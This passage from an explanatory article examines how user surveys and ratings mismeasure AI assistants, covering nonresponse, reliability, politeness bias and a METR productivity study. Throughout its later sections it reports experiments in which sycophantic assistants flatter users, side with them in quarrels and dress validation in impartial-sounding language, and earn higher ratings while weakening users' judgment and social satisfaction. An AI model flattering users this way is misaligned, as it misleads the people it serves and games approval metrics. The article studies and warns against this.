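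Dissatisfied people were more likely to answer the government survey, but they seem to have been less likely to answer in the customer-care study. People may answer a workplace survey because they want something to change, whereas a customer whose chat went badly may leave. A company can't assume that its silent users are unhappier than the ones it hears from.

Weighting can make the estimate worse. In a hypothetical example from Auerbach, half of all employees are dissatisfied, and 47 percent of respondents say they are. But satisfied employees are more likely to become supervisors, and the few dissatisfied supervisors are especially keen to answer, while dissatisfied employees in other jobs rarely answer. Weighting by supervisor status lowers the estimate to 35 percent, which increases the error from 3 percentage points to 15. A company that weighted survey responses by whether users have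 a paid subscription would run a similar risk, because satisfaction affects who subscribes.

### When the bias cancels between two versions

A company choosing between two versions of an assistant may only need to know which one satisfies users more, and some biases distort that comparison much less than they distort an estimate of how satisfied users are. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied with version A and 50 percent with version B, and satisfied users answer twice as often as dissatisfied users in both groups. The survey will show 75 percent satisfied with A and 67 percent with B. The difference shrinks from 10 points to about 8, but A still scores higher. If the two versions satisfied users equally, their scores would be equal.

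For average ratings, the bias in each group is:

bias = (1 − r) × (average of those who answered − average of those who did not)

When two versions are compared, the bias from users who don't answer cancels out if it is the same for both. Random assignment makes the two groups of users alike at the start, but the version they use may still affect whether they answer.

In *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019) used simulated A/B tests at Google to show how nonresponse can distort a comparison. Users in the two groups were equally satisfied, but 15 percent answered in one group and 9 percent in the other, and the version users saw also affected which kinds of users tended to answer. Comparing the answers directly gave a false difference in satisfaction of 7 percentage points.

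Yildiz and colleagues then tried several statistical corrections. When the corrections used the exact user traits that affected both satisfaction and whether people answered, one method removed nearly all of the bias on average, although a typical estimate was still off by about 6 points. With only imperfect substitutes for those traits, which is what a real company would have, the same method did worse than no correction at all. A steadier method still left a false difference of about 3 points. These simulations were also a fairly easy test, because satisfaction never directly affected who answered.

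A difference in response rates between versions is a warning sign, but equal rates don't prove that the comparison is fair. Suppose 60 percent of users are satisfied with each of two versions, one flattering and one candid. Users who enjoy the flattery are in a good mood and answer, while those who find it cloying close the window. With the candid version, both pleased users and users who want to complain about the criticism answer. The flattering version could then score higher even if the two response rates were the same.

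| Version | Satisfied users who answer | Dissatisfied users who answer | Overall response rate | Measured satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 10% | 5% | 8% | 75% |
| Candid | 8% | 8% | 8% | 60% |

The flattering version would appear to be ahead by 15 points, and the response rates would give the company no reason to doubt this. These rates are invented, and flattery might have the opposite effect if contented users saw no reason to answer. A company could check by following up with a random sample of users from both groups who did not answer.

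Differences in who stays can also distort the comparison, sometimes by favoring the version that loses more of its dissatisfied users. In OpenAI's April 2025 test, trial users were more likely to return daily to HH, the version they preferred. Suppose a flattering version keeps many of its dissatisfied users, so that Δp in Apple's formula is 0.1, while a candid version loses more of them and has a Δp of 0.3. If true satisfaction is 60 percent for both, a survey of active users will show about 63 percent for the flattering version and 68 percent for the candid one, only because more of the candid version's dissatisfied users have left. To avoid this, the company can survey everyone it assigned to each version, whether or not they still use the assistant.

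Having a model score every transcript would avoid the differences in who answers, but the model's errors might not cancel out between two versions of an assistant either. GPT-4.1 overrated polite conversations that left the job unfinished. If one version is more charming than the other, its scores would probably be inflated more.

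## Checking whether the answers are consistent and accurate

Even if every user answered, the answers could be wrong. Suppose someone planning a cafe would rate an evening with an AI assistant 3 out of 5 if they thought about it carefully. If they press 2 on a bad day and 4 on a good one, the error is random noise. If the assistant's praise leads them to press 4 every time, the error is a systematic bias.

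A company can find random error by measuring the same thing twice and seeing how far the results differ. Repeating the measurement won't reveal systematic error, because the second answer is wrong in the same way as the first. To find it, the company has to ask in a different way or compare the answers with a record of what happened.

### Measuring the same thing twice

In a test-retest check, people answer the same question about the same thing twice, and the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates how reliable they are. Since users can't repeat a session exactly, a company could show them the transcript of an old one and ask them to rate it again. After an hour, they may remember their first rating, which makes ratings look more reliable than they are. After a month, they may have found out that something the assistant made, such as a cafe budget, was wrong, and a lower rating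 would then be a real change of mind. A gap of a few days is probably a reasonable compromise.

A company can check the reliability of a long-form survey in one sitting by seeing whether questions on the same matter get similar answers. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the number of questions and the average correlation between them. Schneider (2022), in *Voice Assistants are Social Actors*, had 100 students talk to an Amazon Echo smart speaker and then rate it. The alphas for the sets of questions ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, and researchers often treat 0.7 as acceptable. One set asked how well 12 adjectives, such as "helpful" and "warm", described the speaker. Its alpha was 0.88 when students answered on a PC, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.38 between any two adjectives, so a set of questions can be fairly reliable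 even if no single question is.

A high alpha isn't always a good sign, because straight-lining through a grid gives perfectly consistent answers and the halo effect also makes answers more alike. Alpha also doesn't measure whether different people would agree. The clinicians in *DistressBench*, for example, barely agreed on their turn-by-turn labels.

### How much ten ratings are worth

When users rate several sessions each, a company can split the variance of the ratings (the square of the standard deviation) into two parts. One part comes from lasting differences between users, since some people rate generously and some have easier work. The other comes from differences among the same user's sessions, including any carelessness in the ratings. If the first part is 0.3 and the second is 0.7, then:

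reliability of one rating = variance between users / total variance = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 0.3

When a user's ratings vary from session to session, a single rating is a poor guide to how satisfied that user usually is. The user may still have rated carefully, because the sessions may really have differed, and a company trying to find bad sessions wants to detect those differences. To distinguish them from careless ratings, the company would need two ratings of the same session.

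A reliability of 0.3 seems realistic. Wang and colleagues predicted a user's rating by reusing a score from the same person's history, and these predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the actual ratings, although each rating was of a single reply.

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k ratings when each has a reliability of r:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

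If r is 0.3, the average of ten ratings has a reliability of 3/3.7, or about 0.81. Two ratings would give 0.46, five would give 0.68 and twenty would give 0.90, so each extra rating helps less than the one before. The formula assumes that the errors are independent. Ten ratings from one cheerful afternoon are all affected by the same mood, so their average is less reliable than that of ten ratings spread over two months.

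The split also shows how much a company can learn about its users as a whole from people who rate often. If 1,000 users rate ten sessions each and r is 0.3, the average of those 10,000 ratings is only about as precise an estimate of the overall average as one from 2,700 different people rating one session each.

The correction for noisy survey questions can also be used in reverse, by multiplying the true correlation by √(reliability of A × reliability of B) to get the weaker correlation that a company will see. Suppose users' typical satisfaction has a true correlation of 0.6 with how much they use the assistant the next month, and the usage figure has a reliability of 0.9. With one rating per user, the company would see a correlation of about 0.31 and might conclude that satisfaction is only weakly related to use. With an average of ten ratings per user, it would see about 0.51. This kind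 of noise may partly explain the weak link that Nam and colleagues found between developers' tone and their later use of a coding assistant, because the model that labeled the tone of messages was often wrong.

Low reliability also shrinks the measured difference between two versions of an assistant. The observed effect size (d) is the true one multiplied by the square root of the reliability, so with a reliability of 0.3, a true d of 0.3 would appear as 0.16. By the 16/d² rule, the company would need about 590 answers for each version instead of 180.

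### Habits that push answers one way

Some people tend to agree with almost any statement, which can inflate the share of users who say an assistant questioned their assumptions. A company could test for this by showing a random half of users the opposite statement, that the assistant accepted their assumptions without question. If 70 percent agree with the original statement and 50 percent agree with its opposite, the two figures add up to 120 percent, so at least 20 percent of users would probably have agreed with both. Mixing the two directions in one questionnaire, as Rehani and colleagues do in their items on uncritical agreement, cancels out some of this error. The company could also ask users to choose between the two statements.

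Social desirability bias arises when people shade their answers to look good. An employee may not want to admit sending a client a report that an AI assistant wrote and nobody checked. A company can estimate how common this is with a list experiment. A random half of employees see four harmless statements about their work and say only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus one saying they have sent such a report. If the averages are 2.1 and 2.4, about 30 percent of employees have sent one, and nobody has had to admit it directly. If only 10 percent admit it when asked directly, embarrassment is a likely reason for the gap. The method needs a large sample because the harmless statements add noise.

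People in different countries also use rating scales differently. In 1995, Chuansheng Chen, Shin-ying Lee and Harold Stevenson reported that high school students in Japan and Taiwan chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, while American students chose the extremes most often. For most questions, this didn't change how the countries' average answers compared. A company can check its scale by asking users in each country to rate the same short transcript. If the transcript averages 4.5 in one country and 3.8 in another, some of the gap between their session ratings may come from how people use the scale, though people in the two countries may also want different things from an assistant.

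### Politeness to the computer that asks

People soften criticism when they give it face to face. In 1999, Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney reported that people also soften criticism of a computer when they give it on that computer. In one of their experiments, 30 Stanford students worked with a text-based computer that presented facts about American culture, gave them a test and then displayed praise for its own performance as a tutor. Ten students then rated the computer on that same machine, ten on an identical machine in another room and ten on paper.

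*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) reports that students gave kinder ratings when they answered on the machine they had worked with, averaging 5.6 compared with 4.5 on the other machine. Nass later wrote that people in these experiments adamantly denied responding to the computer socially.

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, leaving out the paper questionnaire, and both groups gave an average of 5.7. One possible explanation is that the original students found it novel for a computer to behave socially at all. Heyselaar also suggests that people may now assume all computers are connected, so they could have been polite on both machines. The new experiment had plenty of people to detect an effect as large as the original, so it should have found one, but it could easily have missed a bias of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations.

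Schneider's experiment used a smart speaker, which is closer to a modern assistant, to ask students 25 questions about university life. The speaker then thanked them, apologized for a problem with their answers, or blamed them for it. Next it asked them to rate it aloud from 1 to 7, with questions such as "How polite was I?", and afterward they rated it again on a PC. Friendliness averaged about 4.9 when the speaker asked and 4.5 on the PC. Even the students it had blamed rated it as friendlier when it asked. Competence averaged about 5.0 both times, so the students may have been polite to the speaker without overstating its abilities. But they always answered the speaker first and aloud, then the PC in writing, so the order or the switch to writing could also explain the difference in friendliness.

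Experiments with smartphones and a humanoid robot have given mixed or null results. For language models, the evidence is less direct. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that people probably respond to chatbots socially, because chatbots are still new and give stronger social cues than a desktop computer. However, *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified the user's tone as blunt in 81.5 percent of conversations and polite in 5.6 percent. Someone who is blunt with an assistant while working might still rate it more kindly when it asks for a rating.

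Being polite may raise ratings. In *Is It Good to Say "Thank You" to ChatGPT?*, some participants could send a ready-made reply thanking the chatbot. Those who used it rated the chatbot's previous response higher, including on how well it had followed their instructions.

Users may therefore give kinder ratings when the assistant itself asks "How did I do?" at the end of a session than when a plain form asks, especially for friendliness and perhaps also if they have just thanked it. Claude Code's question refers to Claude by name instead of "I", which might reduce the effect a little. A company could test for this effect by randomly choosing whether the assistant or a plain form asks. It would need to do this for each version of the assistant it is comparing, because users may be more reluctant to criticize a warm, flattering assistant than a brusque one.

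### Developers who felt faster than they were

Changing who asks the questions can reveal a bias, but a company needs a measured result to tell which set of answers is closer to the truth. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) compared answers with measured results in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a study for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems.

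They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers provided real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Chance then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They typically recorded their screens, and they logged the time they spent on each task. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The trial measured the effect of AI as:

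change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

Because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, Becker and colleagues adjusted the result using the developers' forecasts.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time taken |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
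| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because there were so few developers, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Even a 2 percent slowdown is far from the 20 percent time saving they believed they had gained.

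The measured times also came from the developers, who logged them task by task. Logging time is much easier than estimating the effect of AI, which requires imagining how long the same work would have taken without it. Other ways of measuring the time showed a similar slowdown.

In the screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made the work feel faster.

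The developers' forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, and a company that checked only these correlations would have thought their judgment quite good. Yet they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down.

### What METR found later

The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to experts working on code they knew well, so it is weak evidence about current assistants. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI had reduced task times by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals included zero, running from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more for the returning developers and from 15 percent less to 9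 percent more for the new ones.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. People who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble logging their time.

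*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall and 12 percent for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If that difference is real, developers have some idea of where AI helps them, even if they misjudge how much.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported value of their work rose only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on which of three questions they answered (METR, May 2026). AI may encourage people to take on quick, less important tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard that few people need. A company that asks users how much time they saved could then overestimate how much value they gained.

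People's answers to the three questions about value were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 10 of the original 359 respondents for suspicious patterns, such as claiming more experience with AI agents than with language models in general. But it cautions that such checks can't show whether people's perceptions are accurate. It examined seven respondents who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Published work was available for two, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

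### Why more answers don't remove a shared bias

If the developers in the 2025 trial were typical of experts like them, surveying 16,000 people instead of 16 would have given a more precise version of the same wrong answer. When n people each give one rating, the typical error in the average is:

typical error = √(bias² + noise² / n)

Suppose the noise, meaning the standard deviation of people's random errors, is 1 point on a five-point scale, and enjoyment of flattery raises everyone's rating by 0.3 points.

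| Number of ratings | Error from noise alone | Typical error including the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Reliability checks wouldn't reveal that flattery had inflated the ratings, and could even make the ratings look more trustworthy. If some users enjoy flattery more than others and rate every flattering session highly, the formula for splitting the variance counts this as a lasting difference between users, which raises the reliability estimate.

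Comparing two versions doesn't remove this bias either, because the bias raises only the flattering version's ratings. If two versions give equally good advice and flattery adds 0.3 points to one of them, a company with 180 ratings for each has about an 80 percent chance of finding that the flattering version is significantly better. With a few thousand ratings for each, the company is almost certain to make that mistake.

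## How users rate a single conversation with a flattering assistant

After a single conversation, people usually rate a flattering assistant higher than a critical one. The size of the gap depends on the survey question, and the critical assistant scores higher on at least one. The clearest evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to one assistant or the other.

### Advice about a real quarrel

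*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI model for eight turns. Some got a model that endorsed what they had done, and the rest got one that disapproved. The endorsing model took the user's side about as often as leading commercial models do. Afterward, participants answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

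| Question | Flattering model compared with critical model | Approximate effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +0.46 | 0.33 |
| Likelihood of returning with similar questions | +0.61 | 0.31 |
| Trust in the model's ability | +0.43 | 0.31 |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +0.45 | 0.27 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.03 | 0.63 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −0.26 |

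The effect sizes are estimated from the published confidence intervals, assuming about 400 people in each group. For quality, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.66, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.4. Dividing the difference of 0.46 by 1.4 gives an effect size of 0.33.

In relative terms, people rated the flattering model's responses 9 percent higher for quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again. By the 16/d² rule, a company would need about 150 ratings of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in quality. A company relying only on these ratings would release the flattering model.

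Flattery had its largest effect on how people saw the quarrel. It changed their belief that they were in the right about twice as much, measured by d, as it changed their opinion of the model. It also made them less willing to apologize, take the initiative to improve things or change their own behavior. A company that asked users only about the model would not have detected these effects.

It is harder to say that these people were wrong. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for fairly ambiguous, low-stakes conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right.

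The other two experiments don't have this problem. About 1,600 people imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum voters had decided that the person in each dilemma was at fault, but participants didn't know that. They read a reply that either agreed with the voters or took the person's side, and then wrote a message to the other person in the dilemma. After a critical reply, 75 percent of the messages contained an apology or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent after a flattering one. Participants still rated the flattering replies higher, by 9 percent in one experiment and about 15 percent in the other.

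All three experiments compare approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear whether flattery raised the ratings or criticism lowered them. If criticism lowered them, a company that wants a candid assistant might recover some of the lost points by wording criticism more gently.

### Flattery that sounds impartial

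Participants judged the flattering and critical models to be objective at the same rate, according to *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), Stanford's account of the research. A company that asks users whether its assistant was objective may therefore fail to detect flattery.

The wording of the replies may have helped hide the flattery. Models rarely told people outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language. In one scenario, a user had pretended to be unemployed for two years and asked whether it was wrong to deceive a girlfriend this way. The model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine desire to understand the relationship "beyond material or financial contribution". A reader could easily think the model had weighed both sides.

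Some participants called a model "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their view. In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, Cheng and colleagues also found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the reply was more objective. A high score for objectivity may therefore come partly from the users whom flattery misleads most.

The same experiment showed that people's ratings of a reply are a poor guide to how much it influences them. Participants who believed an AI had written the reply rated it about 0.6 points lower for quality and 1.1 points lower for integrity than those who believed a person had. But this belief made no significant difference to how far flattery changed their view of the dilemma.

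Candid assistants fared worse in political conversations. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people, comparing chatbots that validated participants' opinions with chatbots that challenged them. People saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. A company that chose between the two by asking users about bias would therefore choose the validating chatbots.

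*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed political issues with chatbots. In the first, three groups talked to GPT-4o about gun control. The chatbot had no special instructions for one group, validated the views of another and questioned those of the third. A fourth group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Chatbots that validated people's views left them with more extreme opinions and more certainty about them, while chatbots that questioned their views had the opposite effect. People who had talked to a validating chatbot also thought more highly of their own intelligence and empathy.

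The third experiment separated validation from facts, which flatterers often combine. Some chatbots gave people facts about the topic, and others only validated or disagreed with them. People's enjoyment depended on validation, but changes in their opinions depended mainly on one-sided facts.

An assistant could therefore mislead people with selective evidence without becoming any more enjoyable, and researchers could not detect this from its enjoyment scores. A supportive assistant that presented both sides might also get high enjoyment scores without making anyone's opinions more extreme. Researchers can find out more directly whether the facts were one-sided by asking a descriptive question, such as "Did it give you any evidence against your view?"

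### Enjoying one chatbot and learning from another

In an experiment published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart asked people how much they had enjoyed the conversation and how much they had learned, and a different chatbot scored higher on each question. Lee (2026) describes the experiment in a Korean blog post, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees with them").

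Each of the 438 participants picked a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with its default settings. People enjoyed talking to the validating chatbot more, felt more drawn to it and were more eager to use it again. Those who got the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. Lee reports the direction of these differences but not their size, so it isn't clear whether the difference in perceived learning was as large as the difference in enjoyment.

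People who feel they learned something may not have, because they may assume that a conversation that took effort must have taught them something. They did write longer messages to the challenging chatbot and explain their thoughts in more depth, and these measures don't rely on their own assessment. But they may have written some of that extra text to defend themselves, and the experiment didn't test whether anyone went on to make a better decision.

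The default chatbot's results for enjoyment, attraction and engagement were similar to the validating one's. Lee takes this to mean that popular chatbots already lean toward validation. Two other studies support this interpretation. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 posts by Reddit users whom voters had judged to be in the wrong, and on average the models sided with the user in 51 percent of cases. In the first study by Rehani and colleagues, people read conversations about stress with chatbots that had no instructions to flatter anyone. The chatbots disagreed so rarely that the researchers had to leave the questions about disagreement out of that analysis.

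Alternatively, people may be content with most chatbots and mark down only the ones that argue. Under either explanation, a company's current assistant may be a misleading comparison. If the current and new versions both flatter users, they could get the same ratings and the same low number of reported disagreements, and the company might conclude that the new version was fine.

The table brings together the evaluative questions from these experiments.

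| What people rated | Which assistant did better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | Flattering | Cheng and colleagues |
| Trust in its ability and integrity | Flattering | Cheng and colleagues |
| Intention to use it again | Flattering | Cheng and colleagues; Hall and Hart |
| Enjoyment | Flattering | Hall and Hart; Rathje and colleagues |
| Lack of bias, in political conversations | Flattering | Rathje and colleagues |
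| Objectivity, in personal conflicts | Neither | Stanford |
| How much they had learned | Challenging | Hall and Hart |

The question about learning may work differently because it is about what the conversation added. A chatbot that repeats a user's own opinion adds little, and the user can admit this while still liking the chatbot. Candid assistants might score better on a question such as "Did you notice anything you had missed before?" for the same reason. But a flattering assistant that offers plenty of one-sided facts could still score well on both questions, because its users would probably feel well informed.

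Users gave each of these ratings after a single conversation, but *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, included a three-week study.

### Thumbs ratings in real use

In everyday use, people bring their own problems and decide whether to rate the answer. In the Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, users rated conversations more favorably than average when the conversations risked distorting their beliefs or when they left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude.

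Flattery explains only part of this. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' beliefs by validating what they already thought, and outright fabrication was rare. But people who handed over judgments or decisions had often asked for what they got, such as a verdict on whether they were in the wrong or a complete message to send to a partner. Some may have pressed thumbs-up simply because Claude did what they asked.

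Approval was well below average when users had apparently acted on what Claude gave them. In the separate sample, people who had sent Claude's messages wrote things like "I regretted it instantly" and "it wasn't me". The researchers could see such regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it. If these users rated Claude at that point, they already knew how the message had been received, so their thumbs-down was close to an answer to a question about how things turned out.

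This finding is partly circular, since regret was often one of the signs. Someone who was pleased with the result of sending a message Claude wrote may have had no reason to come back and mention it. So the low ratings can't show how often people regret following Claude's advice.

People who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval. In about 50 such cases from the separate sample, users had come to believe things like elaborate conspiracy theories. Some had ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result, and the consequences included financial losses and legal trouble. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. So a bad outcome can lower the rating only if the user recognizes that the assistant's advice contributed to it.

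The data come only from Claude, and the AI classifier that sorted the conversations sometimes made mistakes. The data also can't show what caused the higher approval. The researchers found similar patterns across all topics, so the result is unlikely to arise only because people rate relationship advice generously whatever it says. It is harder to rule out that people who look for validation also give more generous ratings.

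The mix of rated conversations also changes over time. The share of them with potential to distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially around June 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. One possibility is that Claude became better at basic tasks, so fewer people pressed thumbs-down over simple failures and other kinds of conversation made up more of the total. If so, a rise in a company's approval rate would reflect a change in who was rating as well as a change in the assistant.

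They also checked whether a preference model, which scores possible responses during training, would favor the same behavior. Anthropic had trained this one to prefer helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 conversations in which a user did things like seek confirmation of a claim or ask what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to draw out the problem behavior. They then sampled 32 responses from Claude to each one. Picking the responses that the preference model scored highest didn't much change how common the behavior was. Training on broader criteria than user approval seems to have removed most of the preference for these responses, but it didn't produce a preference against them.

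### When flattery becomes annoying

Flattery can also lower ratings. Yu and Rau found that trust fell once replies went beyond mild support. How an assistant combines agreement with friendliness also seems to matter.

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Yuan Sun and Ting Wang tested 224 people's reactions to a chatbot, varying how friendly it was and whether it adapted its answers to fit the user's opinions. Adapting made a less friendly chatbot seem more authentic and increased people's trust in it, but had the opposite effects for a friendly chatbot. People may take agreement as a considered opinion when it comes from a reserved speaker, but as another attempt to charm them when the speaker is already friendly.

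Cheng and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern. In one of their experiments with imagined dilemmas, some replies were warm and human-like and others were neutral and machine-like. Their estimates imply that flattery raised trust in the model's integrity by about 0.6 points when the style was neutral, but by almost nothing when it was warm. The evidence for this difference is weak, because its confidence interval extends almost to zero. The researchers found no similar effect for quality, trust in the model's ability or intention to return.

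Fawning can put people off. Readers disliked it in the second study by Rehani and colleagues, though they might have been more forgiving of a chatbot that fawned over them.

The same research found two other obstacles to writing a question that detects flattery. Chatbots that readers considered more sycophantic also tended to seem more empathetic to them, so a company that rewarded high empathy scores might encourage flattery. The researchers also asked whether the chatbot was sincere and natural, but they dropped those items because the answers were not consistently related to the rest of the scale. One possible reason, suggested by Sun and Wang's results, is that agreement can make a chatbot seem either more or less genuine, depending on how friendly it is.

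Some people notice flattery and like it anyway. Caddy (2026), in *I thought AI's constant praise was annoying*, describes meeting people who love the praise and quotes the remark "I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits". A user like this could truthfully report that an assistant flatters them and still give it the top rating. It helps to ask about flattery and satisfaction separately, because users who notice flattery may not lower their rating for it.

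People are annoyed mostly by the manner of flattery, such as fawning or praise they don't think they deserve, but the content can do more damage. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person in a quarrel or consider that person's point of view, and whether the style was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how much people's judgment shifted. A company that responded to complaints by cutting the compliments could therefore raise its ratings while its assistant took the user's side just as often.

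## What repeated and delayed surveys show about flattery

Ratings of a single conversation favor flattering assistants, but they can't show what happens to people who use one for weeks. To find out, researchers can survey the same people repeatedly, or wait to survey people until they know how the assistant's advice turned out.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

Ibrahim and colleagues ran five studies in the United States between January and April 2026, with 3,075 participants. Participants who used an assistant discussed personal problems with a version of GPT-4o. The sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, and the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides. Because language models tend to flatter by default, the researchers ran the neutral replies through the model again to remove any remaining affirmation. Two of the studies also included a challenging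 assistant, which questioned the user's views. The neutral assistant makes it easier to isolate the effect of flattery than in the experiments on personal quarrels by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, which compared only approval with disapproval.

The first three studies suggest why flattery might affect friendships. In the first, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want when discussing a problem. They valued emotional support (d = 0.77) and esteem support (validation and recognition of their strengths, d = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI. In the second, 391 people talked to one of the assistants, and those with the sycophantic one reported getting more of both kinds of support (d = 0.54 and 0.73), but not significantly more information or practical advice. In the third, 592 people named someone they would normally turn to. After talking to the sycophantic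 assistant, they expected it to take more effort to make that person understand them (d = 0.18) and felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26).

The fourth study, the three-week trial, randomly assigned 1,364 people to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. The researchers asked those with an assistant to have 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. Participants chose from 16 topics that the researchers had designed around possibly unwise actions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one.

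| What the surveys asked about | Result for the sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|
| **After each conversation** | |
| Feeling understood by the assistant | Higher, and the lead grew over time |
| How helpful the conversation was | Higher |
| Mood | Better |
| Intention to act on the advice | Stronger |
| Certainty about their own view | No significant difference |
| **Over the weeks or at the end** | |
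| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant as a source of advice | Weaker by 0.37 points out of 7 (d = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real-world social contact | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (d = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

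A company that relied on the session ratings would have chosen the sycophantic assistant, even though each person answered the same evaluative question up to 12 times. But users of that assistant were less satisfied with the time they spent with other people, although they spent about as much time with them.

Ibrahim and colleagues think this happened because the sycophantic assistant made people feel almost as understood as their friends did. With the neutral assistant, participants felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. With the sycophantic assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41 percent of the difference in social satisfaction. But the researchers did not vary the gap at random, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the difference in satisfaction.

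The finding about social satisfaction is fairly fragile. The researchers planned the measure in advance but classed it as exploratory. Of their four main outcomes, only the preference for advice from people over AI changed significantly. A score of 5.51 out of 7 is still high, and the two averages alone can't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or the neutral assistant raised it. About 16 percent of people with an assistant didn't complete all 12 sessions, though the rate did not differ significantly between assistants.

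### Harm that nobody had to notice

The trial could detect this effect because it compared randomly assigned groups' answers to questions about their social lives. Participants did not have to recognize flattery or even suspect that the assistant had affected them, and someone who answered 5 could have been thinking only about a dull dinner with friends.

The comparison group was essential because a company that surveyed only the users of a flattering assistant, and got an average of 5.51, would probably conclude that their social lives were fine. Asking users whether the assistant had affected their friendships would require them to imagine the past three weeks without it, which is as hard as estimating how long a programming task would have taken without AI. If the question doesn't mention the assistant, users only have to describe their social lives, and researchers can compare the groups.

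The sycophantic assistant did not differ from the others in its effect on general emotional well-being, so a standard well-being questionnaire would have missed the problem. A company has to guess which part of life flattery might affect and ask about it. If it tests twenty outcomes, about one will look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so it should repeat any surprising result with new users.

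A study also needs many more people to detect the harm of flattery than its appeal. By the 16/d² rule, it would need about 400 people per group to detect the difference in social satisfaction, but only about 30 to detect the difference in esteem support. A small pilot could therefore show convincingly that users feel validated, yet have too few people to detect any harm.

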